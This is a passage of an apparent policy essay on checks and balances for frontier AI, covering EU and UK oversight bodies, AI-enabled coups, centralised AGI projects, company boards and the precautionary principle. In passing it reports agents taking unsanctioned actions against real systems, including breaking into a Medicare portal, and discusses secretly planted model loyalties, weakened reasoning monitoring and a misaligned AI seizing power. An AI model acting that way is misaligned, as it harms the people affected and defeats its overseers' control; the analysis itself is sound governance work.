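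Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full powers over these models. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other bodies can push the AI Office to act or restrain it. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The AI Office must consult a board of member-state representatives before evaluating a model. National authorities enforce most of the rules on how businesses use AI. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. These are checks and balances in Madison's sense, because each body has some power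 over what another does.

Testing and permission remain largely with the developer, which runs the required tests itself and does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model. An alert from the scientific panel allows the AI Office to act but does not require it to. If the office ignores a warning, citizens who fear the model will usually find it much harder to go to court than a developer that has been fined.

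The AI Office also has a milder version of the AEC's problem. It belongs to the Commission department that promotes Europe's AI industry, and some of its units support AI research and innovation. The Commission does not sell models, and its decisions can be appealed, so its conflict of interest is smaller than OpenAI's. But an official who wants to withdraw a promising European model from the market might have to explain the decision to superiors who are also responsible for the industry's growth. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would remove that pressure, although the agency would need to recruit its own specialists.

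A developer must report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay", and that part of the Act sets no fixed deadline (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A code of practice sets more detailed deadlines, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute has expertise but hardly any formal power. Its staff test what frontier models can do, try to get past their safeguards, and study how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The institute has no statutory mandate. It tests models that companies choose to submit and publishes findings, but it cannot order a developer to change anything. Schwab and colleagues found that all of Britain's binding law on AI was in two statutes, one on online safety and the other on crime and policing.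 Neither puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Under this arrangement, a company may be more willing to show an unfinished model to the institute, which cannot fine it. The institute can also report an awkward result without having to defend its own licensing decision. But it still has a conflict of interest, because it is part of the government department that promotes British AI. In July 2026 it also disclosed nineteen cases in which agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems or people during its tests. A testing body, like a developer, therefore needs someone else to investigate its mistakes.

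### Twenty jurisdictions

The British pattern is common. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the UK, as well as the EU. They left out the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a result.

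Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil had more than half of the binding ones, and ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings include both.) In 90 of the 136, the party being evaluated could do the evaluation itself. Most named a kind of test without defining what counted as failing it.

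Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Almost half of the 144 public bodies in the study had some enforcement powers, but these were mostly ministries and regulators that existed long before general-purpose AI, such as financial supervisors. The bodies that test AI and the bodies with enforcement powers are usually separate institutions with no legal connection between them.

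The 22% figure is a rough guide. It counts provisions, so a strict duty on every developer counts the same as a minor rule for courts. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well, and they excluded defence and national security. Most importantly, they recorded what the texts require, not what people do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Non-binding rules can therefore have real force. In both countries, though, they mainly affect banks and government suppliers, and give officials little control over how a foreign company trains a model.

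### Separation or a missing link

A body that investigates without enforcing can still be part of a good system. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, the same year it split the AEC. An investigation might have to criticise the department's own regulators. The board's recommendations are not binding, but the transport secretary must answer each one in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

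Most of the twenty jurisdictions have nothing like that duty to answer. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority. For example, before Astra's release, the UK institute found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks, and it warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. OpenAI published the warning in its system card, but no British authority had a duty to consider it or the power to order OpenAI to fix the problem before release.

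This is more a gap than a useful separation of powers, and Parliament could close it without giving the institute any power to punish. The institute would send serious findings to a named regulator, which would have to decide what to do within a fixed period and publish its reasons. The company could appeal to a court. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps on their own, before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. They are right about access to a national market, but Parliament cannot control on its own what OpenAI trains in the United States.

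### Delay, blame and scarce experts

A warning can also be lost each time it passes from one body to another. Suppose a tester detects 90% of dangerous models, and its findings must pass to the body that decides, then to the enforcer, then to the company. If each of these three hand-offs works 90% of the time, the system stops 0.9⁴, or 66%, of dangerous models. A single agency with equally good tests and no hand-offs would stop 90% if it acted on every finding. If it set aside 27% of its findings, it would do no better than the divided system.

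On these invented figures, separation is worthwhile only if a conflict of interest would lead a single agency to suppress more than about a quarter of warnings. If a duty to respond made each hand-off 98% reliable, the divided system would stop 85% of dangerous models, and the single agency would match that only if it suppressed no more than 6% of warnings. Nobody has measured these rates for AI. The AEC's cooling hearings suggest that conflicts of interest can lead to important warnings being suppressed, but they do not show how often.

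Delay is the most common objection. Developers can point to the NRC, which did not authorise the construction of a new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Regulation was only part of the reason, since utilities had started to cancel orders before Three Mile Island as demand slowed and costs rose. A deadline can also limit the delay. If an outside judge had received the Astra case on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its concern, and had 30 days to decide, the decision would have been due on 6 September, three days after the actual release. But OpenAI was still collecting evidence in August. If the 30 days had begun with its final classification on 1 September, the release would have come about four weeks late. That delay would have been a real drawback, especially for security teams that wanted Astra to find flaws in their own systems, but it is modest for the first model that OpenAI had placed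 at the Critical level.

Dividing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure, as it did in disease control in the Eastern Cape. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership clearly made the decision on Astra. A law can reduce this problem by naming one body to make each decision and requiring it to publish its reasons, but some of the problem will remain because a regulator that relied on a bad test will always have a partial excuse.

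Few people can test frontier models well, and if the government spread them over six agencies, none might have enough. This is the hardest objection to separating these functions, but separation does not require every agency to have its own testing laboratory. Judges who are not surgeons decide medical negligence cases by questioning experts from both sides, and an AI regulator could likewise judge evidence that someone else had produced. The EU's AI Office already buys technical help from METR, a non-profit evaluator, for assessing whether people could lose control of a model. How far anyone can trust such evaluators depends partly on who pays them and what access they get. The regulator would still need some specialists, because an official who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one will approve whatever the laboratory recommends.

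## Checks on whoever controls the most capable systems

A court order requiring a developer to withdraw a model works only if managers comply or the police make them. A president or chief executive who wants to defy the court also needs staff who will go along with it. A small group that commanded AGI might not need anyone else's help, and it could then ignore the rule-makers, testers and judges who were supposed to restrain it.

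### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

The argument is that rulers and executives have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that AI workers could replace those people. Refusals, leaks and resignations would then no longer limit what a leader could do. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this argument to the seizure of a country. *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture by Rozenshtein (2025), applies a version of it to the everyday work of the American presidency.

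The first premise has good historical support. In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army and secret police joined a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but special forces commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Civil servants seldom refuse so openly. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, points out that federal employees can delay an instruction, misinterpret it or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders in the White House and find that nothing happened.

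But needing other people's cooperation is often a weak check, because it is easy to get. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy refused too, but the next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. A leader can keep asking until somebody agrees, much as a developer might try one jurisdiction after another. The refusals still mattered, because the public saw from them that something was badly wrong, and the outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency. So the premise holds in a weaker form, in that needing many helpers makes an abuse more likely to be exposed, even though it doesn't make the abuse impossible.

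The second premise is about how many helpers a leader will need. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a Defense Department programme for analysing video, in which 20 people using AI do work that once took 2,000. If each person in an illegal programme had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, exposure would be almost certain with 2,000 people but about 18% likely with 20 (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real people's choices are not independent, because they influence one another, but a leader could also reduce the risk of exposure further by picking the 20 most loyal people.

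Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey whoever is in charge. Someone involved in training a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally for years and then served that person at a critical moment. Or a few people could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons. An honest inspection of a model's instructions might reveal that it was told to obey whoever is in charge, but would probably miss a secret loyalty.

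The obvious objection is that governments are still far from running on AI. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, acknowledge that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works, and they expect official adoption to keep lagging behind business. By April 2026 federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Adoption is broad, but the number of uses doesn't measure how much power agencies have given up. An agency that adds another tool for summarising documents can still refuse an order. A coup also needs physical force, and no army yet has enough robots to hold a capital city without soldiers.

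However, AI can weaken the cooperation check without replacing anyone. Rozenshtein reports that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. The department later used AI to assess whether the weekly work employees described was critical. The same technology could search every official message for signs of disloyalty. Rozenshtein also imagines a model trained on a president's speeches and orders that checks each memo against the president's likely wishes. A president usually has time for 20 or 30 major issues, and such a model would apply his likely wishes to all the others. These uses don't require AGI, although a coup without soldiers or officials probably would.

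To support the third premise, O'Keefe and colleagues compare AI agents with the officials they might replace. The law protects officials who refuse unlawful orders, and those who obey such orders may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also have consciences and sometimes talk to the press, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Nothing comparable would restrain an AI agent designed to be obedient and good at keeping secrets. Agents might also finish an unlawful operation before a judge could stop it. If they acted online, for example by hacking a rival politician, it might be hard to prove that they worked for the government.

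This comparison is about how AI systems will behave by default, which designers can change. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's systems could comply automatically with court orders and report abuses to Congress. Such a system might be a better check than an employee who fears losing a pension. But Rozenshtein notes that researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. A leader who could retrain the model could also train it to stop complying and reporting, which is easier than changing how three million people behave. The design would therefore protect the public only if no one person could change it.

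A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that an attempted coup would make it easy for a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from its users') to take power for itself, because the plotters couldn't easily use other people to control it. This risk should discourage careful plotters, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway and lose control of both the AI and the country.

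On present evidence, the second premise is the weakest, because governments and armies still depend on people. The third depends on design decisions that companies and governments are making now, before AI does most of the work.

### One project or several

Some people who fear the power of AI companies want the government to take control of them. Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. In June 2026 President Trump said he was open to partial public ownership, which Senator Bernie Sanders also favours (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Adam Thierer objects in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control.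 Ackerman has identified a real danger, but nationalisation would move command of AI from several company heads to one president. Partial ownership would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates without necessarily giving the public any control over them.

The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which also published the work on coups. The table sets out the main considerations.

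| | One government-led project | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Fewer systems to protect and more government help, but a more tempting target | More systems to protect, though the government could require or supply strong security |
| Racing | No rivals at home, but China might speed up | Pressure to neglect safety, which regulation could reduce |
| Abuse of power | A few people control the best systems | Rivals have the skill and a motive to expose wrongdoing |
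| Ease of oversight | One set of rules and one place to inspect, but the inspector may answer to the project's owner | More places to inspect, but results are easier to compare |

Pooling Western computing power might reduce racing or make it worse. It might give the United States a bigger lead over China, and so more time to slow down when the systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a project that politicians had created to beat China would be hard to pause. Competing companies also have some reasons to be careful. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or examine a rival's model for faults.

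The effect of centralising on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems for an attacker to defeat, but if it were much larger than all the separate projects combined, it might have more employees and buildings to protect. It would also attract more determined thieves. Forethought thinks centralising would probably do more to keep stolen models from weaker groups than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

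The difference between one project and several is clearest for abuse of power. A single project would have no competitor with similar systems, and few people outside it would know enough to detect a secret loyalty. It would also have less reason to sell its best services, so everyone else would have weaker tools to resist it. It would probably work more closely with the White House, since a president can supervise one project much more easily than five. Congress could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought points out that a government can reverse such a policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good services to survive. For these reasons, Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful, although it calls the overall effect very unclear.

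Not everyone who favours having several AGI projects thinks this would be safer in every way. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards, which is another instance of the unilateralist's curse. But if a single project abused its power, nobody of comparable strength could oppose it. There is therefore good reason to prefer one project if the main worry is accidents, and several if it is dictatorship.

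One compromise would let a single, closely watched project do only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Competing companies would then finish their own versions and sell them. This would remove much of the domestic race while denying the project the profits and political influence that come with customers. But the project would still control the model on which all the others were built, and a secret loyalty planted in it might spread to every company's product. The companies would need enough access to the original model to check it for secret loyalties.

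On balance, several regulated developers seem safer than one project if they are independent of each other and of the president. Five companies that all depend on the same official for contracts and permits might offer little more protection than a single project.

### Safety features for a government project

A government might centralise development anyway, perhaps in a crisis. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) prepares for this case without recommending it. She draws on interviews with experts on AI safety and governance and on the practices of other dangerous industries. She lists three priorities for such a project. It should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people. It should keep open the option of abandoning rapid development if it can't proceed safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens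 after it succeeds, including how to avoid provoking a war. She then proposes seven safety features.

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run at once; longer pauses need approval from more senior people |
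| Board | Technical experts with legal authority from Congress approve major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | A separate body tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises |
| Verification project | Researchers develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work |

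The pause system is modeled on Toyota's factories, where workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord. An employee who feared an imminent danger would tell one designated person, who would halt the run. That person would keep away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. At several points, such as before training and before using a new model inside the project, the technical team would also have to make an evidence-based case that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would then have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone could yet make such a case for a very advanced model, so she expects long pauses.

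Limits on automated research would help people keep up with checking the work of the project's own AI. If AI systems made research 30 times faster, human reviewers might need to spend 30 times as many hours checking it. A project that did not hire more reviewers would have to slow its AI researchers down or let much of their work go unchecked.

These are good safeguards against a project that makes mistakes, but they would do much less against leaders who wanted to misuse a model that worked perfectly. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her report, apart from a plan for responding to an attempted coup inside the project. She also wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, partly so that the board itself does not become too powerful. The board could therefore approve a model as safe and then have no say if the president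 used it to spy on opponents.

The board might not stay independent, either. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on the body that oversees the safety of American nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court has moved towards the theory that the president must control the whole executive branch, which would make it easier for him to dismiss its members. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes an inspector general, who would be vulnerable to dismissal too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

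A project would therefore need a check on how leaders used its models as well as on how staff built them. Congress could forbid certain domestic uses unless a court or a cross-party committee approved them, and could divide the digital keys to the most capable model between institutions so that no official could start it alone. Rozenshtein suggests requiring Congress's approval before the executive deploys highly capable AI, but he notes that a president can veto limits on his own power. Such a law would be much easier to pass as a condition of funding the project than after a president had come to depend on the project.

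### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

As long as private companies build the most capable systems, the most direct check on a chief executive is the board of directors. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual arrangements meant to stop investors from fully controlling the board.

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of its directors, and that number was to rise to a majority of the board within four years. They also receive notice of certain major corporate changes, and they choose their own successors after consulting the company. The Trust has chosen several directors, including Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

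The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. They can only elect directors who might do so, and those directors also have to consider the shareholders' interests. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company designed this as a safeguard in case the arrangement worked badly, but it also leaves the Trust weakest when investors are united against it.

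Anthropic's shares were due to go on public sale on 19 November 2026, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter. A public company has many more owners, so it may be harder to assemble a supermajority against the trustees. But directors who watch the share price every day may find it harder to delay a profitable model, whoever elected them.

OpenAI's formal check is stronger. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares at the time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California,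 who therefore have some influence over whether it keeps them.

Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, which weakens this check. Foundation directors voting to remove the company's directors would mostly have been voting to remove themselves and each other. The terms required slightly more separation within a year, including a committee chair who does not sit on the company's board. The committee would also have to initiate any halt itself, because the company's leadership decides on releases, as it did with Astra.

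The best-known use of such power came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which then controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

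Here the cooperation of many people protected an executive from a formal check. If AI did most of a company's research, the board would have less reason to fear a walkout, but so would a chief executive whom the board had tried to dismiss. If he still controlled the computers and the model weights, he might carry on without the directors or the staff. For its vote to take effect, a board therefore needs a way to transfer control of those systems immediately, and people outside the chief executive's circle who know how to do it.

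### AI as a fourth actor

The proposals so far treat AI as something people control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced systems already function as centres of power themselves. It proposes recognising them as a fourth actor that shares power in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the gorilla in the room that nobody mentions. The claim is about what AI does in society, and the paper does not say that AI is conscious or deserves legal rights.

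They think lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap". The law treats AI variously as a product, as infrastructure and as an online platform, and each comparison leads to different rules. Product safety law, for example, focuses on when a system enters the market, after the developer has made most of the important choices. Data protection law lets a person challenge an individual decision but does little when a system gradually changes what a whole country reads.

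Their map traces how economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical power move among the four actors. A bank's lending model, for instance, has economic power over applicants, and a system that selects the news affects what people know and the stories they believe. If a welfare agency let a model decide claims, the map would show some of the state's authority moving to the AI, and perhaps to the enterprise that supplied it. The map's main use is to find places where one actor has gained power and nobody else has gained a way to resist it.

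Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a remedy that draws on federalism and the separation of powers. They want many centres of authority at different levels, with checks that change as AI takes on new roles, so that each of the four actors limits the others. They contrast this with rules that companies merely comply with and governments revise after something goes wrong. The design assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and would be of little use where courts and companies already answer to one ruler.

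Calling AI an actor does help with harms that no single person chose. If banks all bought similar lending models, they might all deny credit to the same group of customers, although no banker had decided to exclude them. Investigators who looked only for a guilty person might miss this. The idea also fits a system that has escaped its developer's control, since it would have power that nobody else could direct.

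Mapping an AI system as a separate actor adds much less when someone controls the system, and it could mislead. An army of perfectly obedient agents is dangerous because all its power belongs to whoever gives the orders. A map that showed the state and its AI as two actors checking each other would make a dictatorship look more balanced than it was. Only a model that could refuse unlawful orders, and that its controller could not secretly retrain, would count as a separate check.

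Treating an AI agent as an actor in its own right could also give its controllers an excuse, since a company might find it convenient to say that the agent had acted on its own. After an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the useful questions were who had set up the test, who was monitoring it and who delayed the warning. Calling the agent an actor makes none of these easier to answer. The law has long had a similar problem with companies, which can own property and face fines while the people who run them escape punishment. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise that current law does not make clear who is responsible when AI makes decisions in practice, but adding a fourth actor does not resolve this. A simpler rule would do more for accountability by requiring every agent with access to important systems to have a named person or organisation answerable for it, and a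 log of its instructions that its controller could not alter.

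## What the precautionary principle asks for

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty alone does not justify inaction against serious harm. It matters for frontier AI because a board that can halt a release, or a court that can order a model withdrawn, will usually have to decide whether a danger is serious enough to act on before scientists agree about it. The principle has appeared in treaties on health and the environment since the 1980s, in several versions that would lead to very different decisions about AI.

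### Harm, evidence and response

Each version of the precautionary principle has three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what people should then do. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use the lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version because it rules out only one excuse for inaction. A government could still do nothing because every available measure cost too much.

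The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners in Wisconsin, is much stronger. It covers any threat to health or the environment and calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also reverses the burden of proof. Normally, a regulator who wants to close a factory has to show that it is dangerous. Under a reversed burden, the owner has to show that it is safe, and if neither side can prove its case, the factory has to close.

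The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a middle version in 2006. It uses maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road, so Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
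- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have results they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes another version, from the philosopher Daniel Steel, which is listed in the table with the other three.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
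|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible | A threat, without full certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Gardiner | Unacceptable | Realistic, but with no reliable probabilities | Choose the least bad worst outcome |
| Steel | Catastrophic | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or greatly restrict the activity |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proposer must prove safety |

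The labels "weak" and "strong" are only a rough guide, because Steel's version has a stricter harm condition than Rio's but calls for a much tougher response. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary practices cannot be ranked by strength at all. It also argues that Gardiner's rule fits people's intuitions less well than a mixture of practices from navigation.

### Risks on both sides

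The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that the strongest versions of the precautionary principle are incoherent and cannot guide anyone. Regulation creates risks too, so a rule against every step that might do harm forbids both the activity and the attempt to stop it.

Golden rice is a common example of the harm precaution can do. Scientists engineered it to supply vitamin A, which many children in poor countries lack. Broughel's *Rules for Robots* cites estimates that European rules on genetically modified crops delayed it by up to ten years. A regulator who considered only the crop's dangers would have overlooked the harm to children who went without it.

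Sunstein's argument is decisive against a literal reading of the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. Nobody fully understands the effects of a new crop or of banning one, so a literal reading would rule out both.

Steel replies that anyone who invokes the principle must apply it consistently. Before recommending a precaution, they must check that the same version of the principle, with the same standards of harm and evidence, does not also rule out that precaution. Paralysis occurs when the standards are so low that they rule out every option. If the standard requires a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, it will often rule out only one option. Gardiner's rule instead avoids paralysis by comparing the worst outcomes of all the options, including the precaution.

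Regulators can also look for a response between a ban and doing nothing. Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* how American officials dealt with nitrites in bacon. Nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of the compounds.

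For AGI, Steel's version of the precautionary principle could still fail his consistency test. If building AGI might lead to catastrophe, and enforcing a ban might lead to nuclear war, his version would rule out both. People would then have to judge which disaster was more likely, a comparison the principle was supposed to let them avoid.

### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson claims that even a very modest precautionary rule conflicts with basic standards of rational choice. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, separates "fatal" outcomes from all others and proves two impossibility theorems. The more powerful one shows that these four conditions cannot all hold:

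- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided the two outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** Any two acts can be ranked, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
- **Archimedes.** If a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

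Peterson considers the last three reasonable, so he gives up the first. Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects some of its premises, above all the Archimedes condition, which sets a rate at which people could trade a risk of catastrophe for ordinary benefits. But Peterson himself describes the idea behind precaution as avoiding some outcomes even when the potential benefit is enormous. Anyone who accepts that idea has already rejected Archimedes, so the contradiction is unsurprising. Steel objects that exact compensation makes little sense when people have only rough likelihoods, such as "not very likely". Boyer-Kassem finds this less convincing, because a better-informed person might have more precise likelihoods.

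Boyer-Kassem also thinks Peterson's precaution condition is a poor version of the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a repair team has two ways to fix a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose the first would kill the team in any of five situations, each with an 8% chance, and the second would kill them in one situation with a 20% chance. Only one of these situations can occur. The first method is twice as dangerous, at 40%, but Peterson's condition favours it because 8% is less than 20%.

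The theorem is also limited because it requires a complete list of possible outcomes. Manufacturers of ozone-destroying chemicals did not foresee the destruction of the ozone layer, and many people think precaution matters most for surprises like that. Peterson defended his theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem repeated his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

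Boyer-Kassem seems right that the theorem does not refute every version of the precautionary principle. But someone who rejects the Archimedes condition by refusing all trade-offs between benefits and the risk of catastrophe would have to give up any benefit, however large, to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Rio's version avoids this problem because it does not rank options. Gardiner's mostly avoids it because it applies only where people care little about the benefits they would lose.

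A decision rule can also be cautious and still allow trade-offs. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) proposes a rule that gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Suppose a project has a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of disaster. Someone who multiplied values by probabilities would go ahead unless the disaster was more than 19 times as bad as the success was good. In one of Buchak's examples of a cautious attitude, a person squares the probability of the better outcome. Success then has a weight of about 90% and disaster about 10%, so this person would refuse if the disaster was more than about nine times as bad as the success was good.

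Buchak adds that people who choose for others without knowing how much risk those others would accept should assume them to be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Frontier developers are in this position because their decisions affect billions of people they have not asked. Gardiner's rule depends on the probabilities being unknown, while Buchak's would still apply if forecasters came to agree on them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* draws the same distinction between two reasons to focus on bad outcomes.

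### Tiny chances of vast harm

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths. If the disaster also prevented ten million billion future lives, the expected loss would rise by ten million lives. Anyone could then demand almost any sacrifice by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Broughel worries that governments will go bankrupt "chasing phantom risks". Buchak's rule does not solve the problem, because squaring probabilities only roughly doubles the weight of a very small chance.

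Defenders of precaution answer that far-fetched dangers should not count. Gardiner requires that the outcomes be realistic, Steel requires a scientifically plausible mechanism, and Peterson's own version ignores negligible risks. According to Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree on some condition of this kind. Setting the threshold is difficult. If a regulator ignored every danger with a probability below one in a million, a thousand separate dangers just under that threshold could add up to a risk of about one in a thousand. A company might also divide one large danger into many small ones that the regulator would ignore.

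However, most people who fear AGI do not rely on tiny probabilities. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. These are guesses, and experts in AI may not be good at forecasting its effects. But a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion has to explain why so many researchers are wrong, and cannot dismiss their worry as a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm.

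### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Opponents of the principle often predict that it will produce many rules against dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner checked this in a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, building on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and there was later at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. To judge this, they looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews and journal articles, in that order.

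Only four of the 88 cases passed. In about a third, including acid rain, the danger was real. In another third, including mobile phones, the science was unsettled. In the rest, the government had never regulated the activity, the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the case was a choice between two risks, as with nitrites.

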